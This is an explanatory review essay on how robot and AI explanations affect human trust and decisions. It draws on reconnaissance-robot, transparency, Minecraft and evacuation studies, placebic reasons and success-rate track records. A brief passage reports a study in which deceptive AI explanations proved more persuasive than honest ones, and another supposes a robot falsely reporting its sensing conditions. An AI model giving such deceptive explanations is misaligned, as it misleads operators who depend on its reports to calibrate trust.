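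The robot decides using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model for making decisions when important facts are hidden. The model contains a probability for each hidden fact, error rates for the sensors and rewards for the outcomes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that gunmen are inside, and the camera misses them 30% of the time but never raises a false alarm. If the camera detects nobody, the chance of gunmen falls to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.5), or 23%. The robot combines such probabilities with the rewards and chooses the option with the higher expected reward.

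The software explains the decision by filling in a sentence with information from one part of the model. The sentence can give the robot's confidence, what its sensors detected, how often its camera misses gunmen, the chance of injury, or the trade-off between safety and delay. The information comes from the model used to make the decision, so the explanation is faithful, though incomplete.

The 202 people in the analysis each completed three missions with one robot. Some had a robot that was always right. Others had one with a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so that about one call in six was wrong, always by declaring a dangerous building safe. These are the results for the faulty robot:

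| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt they understood its decisions (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Compliance and correct decisions give a rough estimate of how well people told right calls from wrong ones. Without explanations, people followed 74.2 of every 100 calls. If 16.7 of the 100 were wrong and people followed x of those, they decided correctly 74.2 − x times by following and 16.7 − x times by overriding. The total was 71.9, so x is 9.5, which means they overrode about 43% of the wrong calls. By the same calculation, they overrode 66% with the three-sensor explanation and 72% with the confidence explanation. They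 also followed more of the right calls, 91% and 96% respectively, compared with 78% without explanations. These estimates are rough because people repeated buildings after a failure, which could have changed the share of wrong calls they met.

Participants who got no explanations were right less often than if they had always followed the robot, which would have made them right about 83% of the time. Those whose explanations included the robot's confidence or covered three sensors were right more often than that, so the explanations must have helped them catch some of the robot's mistakes.

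The two-sensor explanation, which covered the chemical detector and the camera, was true but hardly helped, because the camera reports no gunmen both when a building is safe and when the camera has failed. The third sensor, a microphone, could pick up a suspicious conversation that contradicted the camera. The value of such a message depends on how much more often the robot gives it when the robot is wrong than when it is right. Suppose five out of six "safe" calls are right, and the robot reports a suspicious conversation with 80% of the wrong calls and 10% of the right ones. That report lowers the odds that the building is safe from 5 to 1 to 0.625 to 1 (5 × 0.1 ÷ 0.8), which is a 38% chance. A message that the robot gives equally often in both cases does not change the odds.

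Explanations made no significant difference for the robot that was always right. Without explanations, people rated the reliable robot's ability at 6.39 and the faulty one's at 4.31. With confidence explanations, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, which reports part of the same data, suggests that people trusted the faulty robot more because its explanations made it more useful. That seems fair, since they could work around its fault. But the similar trust ratings are a little worrying, because an officer could not use them to decide which robot to send for repair.

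People who heard only the robot's confidence, given as a percentage, also felt that they understood how it made decisions, although the percentage didn't explain that or show that the camera was at fault. The percentage helped because the robot's other sensors sometimes contradicted the camera, which lowered its confidence. If all the sensors had shared the same error, the robot would have reported high confidence even though it was wrong.

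Wang, Pynadath and Hill excluded incomplete records, all of which came from groups that received explanations. If the people who dropped out were impatient, those who remained in these groups may have been more careful than the people in the other groups. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) reuses these data, so it is not an independent replication.

### Three levels of transparency

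Later experiments often use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model by Chen and colleagues. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes each of the model's levels of transparency as supporting one of these.

| Level | What the robot discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
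| 1 | Its state, goals, plans and progress | "I'm going east to an unsearched room." |
| 2 | Its reasoning and its limits | "The north floor looks weak, but my scan is ten minutes old." |
| 3 | Its predictions and the chances of success or failure | "East should take 8 minutes. North has a 10% chance of collapse." |

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested the model on 131 students who chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half of the 200 missions, the display showed little more than how the software ranked the vehicles' capabilities by importance. For the other half, it also showed the software's score for each vehicle and the hazards, such as rain, that the software had considered. A careful student could therefore spot a hazard the software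 had missed.

Among students who got no information about the software's confidence, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 85% to 91%. They overrode wrong advice 72% of the time with the sparse display and 73% with the fuller one. With the fuller display, they also decided about a second faster and reported a slightly lower workload. So the extra information mostly made people more willing to accept correct advice, without making them noticeably better at catching wrong advice, even though the errors were visible on the screen.

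These students had been right 84% of the time on practice missions without advice. Judging by their acceptance and override rates, they were right about 82% of the time with the advice and the sparse display, and about 86% with the full display. The comparison is rough because the practice missions were few and came first, but it suggests that an adviser less accurate than its user helps little unless the user can see how it reached its advice.

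Another group of students saw whether the software was "highly" confident (90% likely to be right) or "somewhat" confident (60%). They overrode more wrong advice when the software was only somewhat confident, but they also rejected more right advice, so there was no net gain. Showing confidence had helped a lot in the reconnaissance study. The results may differ because these students could work out the answer from the map, while the scout's partner had no other way of knowing what was in the building.

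The effect of transparency also depends on how reliable the software is. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people advice that was reliable either 65% or 90% of the time. More transparency eliminated the extra disuse of the less reliable software, but not the extra misuse of the more reliable software. Checking reliable software less often is sensible, but people who stop looking at a display won't see the rare mistakes it could reveal.

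Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, eight of them based on the SAT model. They found an overall trend towards better situation awareness and performance, and only two experiments showed a higher workload. The results varied with the task and the display, and researchers had turned the SAT levels into displays in different ways. Twelve experiments used participants who were not experts in the simulated work. More than half of the experiments were military and only one came from robotics, so the review gives only indirect support for putting such displays on a rescue robot.

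### Help for novices, a distraction for experts

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) studied people who had to keep working, unlike someone choosing between two vehicles on a screen, who can stop and read. In the computer game Minecraft, a person built a house while a robot teammate gathered and crafted materials. The robot chose its actions with small decision trees. One version of the display showed the robot's current choice in a short phrase, another showed the whole tree with the active branch highlighted, and a third showed neither.

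In the first experiment, 48 people only watched the game, which stopped every two minutes for questions about what was happening. Both kinds of explanation improved their comprehension of the robot's decisions, but only the tree improved their predictions of what the robot would do next. Neither improved their perception of the current situation, probably because they could already see the robot's view.

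In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts by how fast they had built it alone. Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but no faster with the tree. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the display also showed the robot's estimate of what they were doing.

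The tree had helped onlookers predict the robot, but it was apparently too much for novices to use while building a house. The experts may have had little to gain, since the robot was designed to cooperate and probably did roughly what they expected. The groups were small, and the researchers separated novices from experts only after seeing the building times. All the participants had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so even the "novices" knew the controls.

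Both novices and experts rated the robot with the tree as a better teammate and more intelligent than the robot without explanations. Someone choosing a display by those ratings would have picked the tree, even though it did not make anyone faster.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also trust a robot too much even after seeing it fail. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues in which participants first watched a robot that was supposed to lead them to an exit. It guided half of them badly. The researchers then spread smoke and set off a fire alarm. Participants followed the robot even if they had seen it fail, and even if they noticed that it was going the wrong way.

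The result surprised the researchers because people in their earlier virtual experiments had not followed a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may make people more eager to hand over responsibility. The participants may also have assumed that nobody would put a useless robot in a building during a fire. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* warns that people might also wait for the robot before they start to leave.

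Robinette and colleagues compared people who had seen the robot succeed with people who had seen it fail. Their results cast doubt on whether people who know a robot is unreliable will act on that knowledge, but they can't show whether an explanation would have protected them. Some people might not have followed the robot if it had said "I have lost the exit," though a plausible reason for its detour might have led more of them to follow it.

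### Reasons that say nothing

In 1978, Ellen Langer and colleagues used the word "placebic" for information that has the form of a reason but no real content. An example is a robot saying, "I turned east because east was the best way to go." The robot could say this about any turn, right or wrong, so the explanation doesn't change the odds that the turn was right, and any trust it adds is unearned.

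*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which people seemed to take the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content, and relied on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. The paper also cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations by GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. In a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who heard in advance why a decision aid might make mistakes trusted it more, although it was unreliable. Wang, Pynadath and Hill compare that explanation to an excuse.

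Explanations can also be deliberately false. According to *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people can find deceptive systems with explanations more persuasive than honest ones. The study was not about robots, but the operator in the van also reads a sentence on a screen and can't easily tell what produced it.

Explanations sometimes lower trust instead. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people trusted a trustworthy system less when given full explanations than when given none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complex. The full explanations therefore made calibration worse by making people too suspicious. Contrastive explanations led to higher trust than full ones, although people did not consistently prefer them.

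Explanations seem to help most when they give people something to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and computers answering questions together, reports that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. It also cites earlier work showing that explanations helped people more when they revealed where an AI might fail than when they were generic. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends making people check actively, for example by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong. An operator could do this for the few turns that put someone at risk, but would soon resent having to do it at every junction.

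### What each measure can show

The experiments often disagree because they measure different things.

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with an explanation | Whether people like it | Whether it is true or useful |
| Stated trust | How reliable the robot seems | Whether it deserves that trust |
| Prediction of the next action | Whether a person's mental model fits the robot | Whether the action will be right |
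| Compliance | Whether people act on the advice | Whether the advice was good |
| Correct overrides and correct acceptances | Whether people tell good advice from bad | How they did it |

Satisfaction and stated trust may be hard to separate, as in the guide-robot study by Young and colleagues. Stated trust also predicts behaviour only weakly. In the study by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, it correlated at 0.71 with how well people felt they understood the robot but at only 0.43 with compliance, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in compliance. In the study by Webb and colleagues, players regained trust after the robot explained its refusal, but that trust was calibrated only if the robot was telling the truth.

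People's ratings of their own situation awareness have the same weakness. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which transparency improved people's answers to factual questions about the situation, but not their ratings of their own awareness.

Prediction is harder to fake, and both the online tests of the self-driving planner CW-Net and the first Minecraft experiment used it. But prediction tests the operator's mental model of the robot. She may correctly predict that the search robot will turn east and still not know whether east is safe, because that requires knowing something about the building.

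*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) advises researchers to combine a trust scale with a behavioural measure such as reliance or compliance. This is better than using ratings alone, but compliance is informative only if the robot is sometimes wrong and the researchers record when. Counting only correct overrides can also mislead. Someone who put on protective gear at every building would override every wrong "safe" call without listening to the robot. She would also waste a minute at each safe building, but researchers would miss this unless they counted correct acceptances too.

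Gegoff and colleagues used a stricter measure, crediting participants for accepting right advice only if they also said correctly whether the software's information was accurate. This avoids crediting people who reach the right answer by luck or habit, and it comes closest to testing whether a listener can check a justification. A fair test should also weigh mistakes by their consequences, because trusting a weak floor is much worse than taking an unnecessary detour.

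### A track record instead of a reason

If explanations often raise trust without improving decisions, it might be better to tell people how often the robot succeeds. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, studied how non-experts use such figures. The analysis included 101 online participants, who judged whether a robot arm would succeed at 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle to the fridge. They saw various combinations of the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and its past success rate and failures on a similar task. The "estimates" were actually past results.

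Higher success rates made people more comfortable with letting the robot try. Descriptions of failures did not, but most participants still found them useful because they wanted to know whether a robot was likely to pick up the wrong bottle or drop the right one. Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's predictions, which were right 61.9% of the time when people saw it.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who always predicted success would have been right about two-thirds of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average, and the videos followed the real success rates. The researchers inferred predictions from people's stated confidence and counted "neutral" as a prediction of failure, which may have made people seem less accurate than they were. Still, even with a correct success rate, people did not predict outcomes well.

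A track record has advantages over an explanation. It reflects faults that nobody can name, and fluent wording can't improve it. It also works for robots whose neural networks nobody can explain. An airport deciding whether to buy a cleaning robot would probably learn more from a thousand varied trials than from any explanation of how the robot chooses its route.

The record has to be long enough, however. A robot that succeeds half the time will succeed in at least four of five trials 19% of the time, so "4 out of 5" is weak evidence that it is reliable. Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes far more trials. Even after 300 floor crossings without a collapse, the true chance of a collapse could still be about 1% per crossing.

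A record is also useful only to the extent that the earlier tasks resemble the current one. Nineteen of Sheidlower and colleagues' participants said that their use of past results depended on how similar the earlier task was. Home robots will get requests that nobody has tested, and the search robot will enter buildings unlike any it has seen. The operator also can't tell from an average which recommendation is bad, and she may stop checking if the average is very good.

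Suppose a search robot's advice about floors is right 98% of the time in clear air and 50% of the time in thick dust, and one room in six is dusty. Overall, the robot is right 90% of the time. An operator who knows only that overall figure, and who is right 70% of the time by herself, should always follow the robot, and will be right 90% of the time. But if the robot tells her when it scanned a floor through dust, she can use her own judgment in those rooms and follow the robot in the others, which raises her success rate to 93%. To do this, she needs both the robot's record for each condition and an explanation that tells her which condition applies. If the robot reports a clear scan when the air was dusty, she will rely on the wrong record.
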